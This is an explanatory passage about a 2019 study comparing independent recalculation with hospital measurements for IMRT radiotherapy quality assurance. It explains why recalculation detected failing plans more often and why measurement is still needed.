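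Kry and colleagues compared the two checks in *Independent Recalculation Outperforms Traditional Measurement-Based IMRT QA Methods in Detecting Unacceptable Plans* (2019). They used 339 results from a programme in which hospitals irradiate a model of a human head and neck with dose meters inside. The meters showed whether the model had received the intended dose, and therefore which plans should have failed. The researchers then checked whether the hospital's own measurements had flagged a problem, and whether a recalculation did.

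The recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as the hospitals' measurements in detecting plans that failed. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the measurements caught at most about one in twelve of those plans. Neither method did well on smaller errors.

The recalculation used reference data on how each type of treatment machine behaves, instead of the hospital's own description of its machine. If that description was wrong, the optimiser and the hospital's planning software shared the error, but the recalculation could expose it. This helps explain a result that may seem surprising, since a measurement uses the real machine and a calculation doesn't. The Space Station's engineers had no second set of figures for their radiator joints, which is partly why their simulation was too optimistic.

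Recalculation can't fully replace measurement, because it starts from the plan and can't detect a machine that fails to deliver what the plan specifies. A hospital that uses both checks can catch a wrong description of the machine by recalculating and a faulty machine by measuring.
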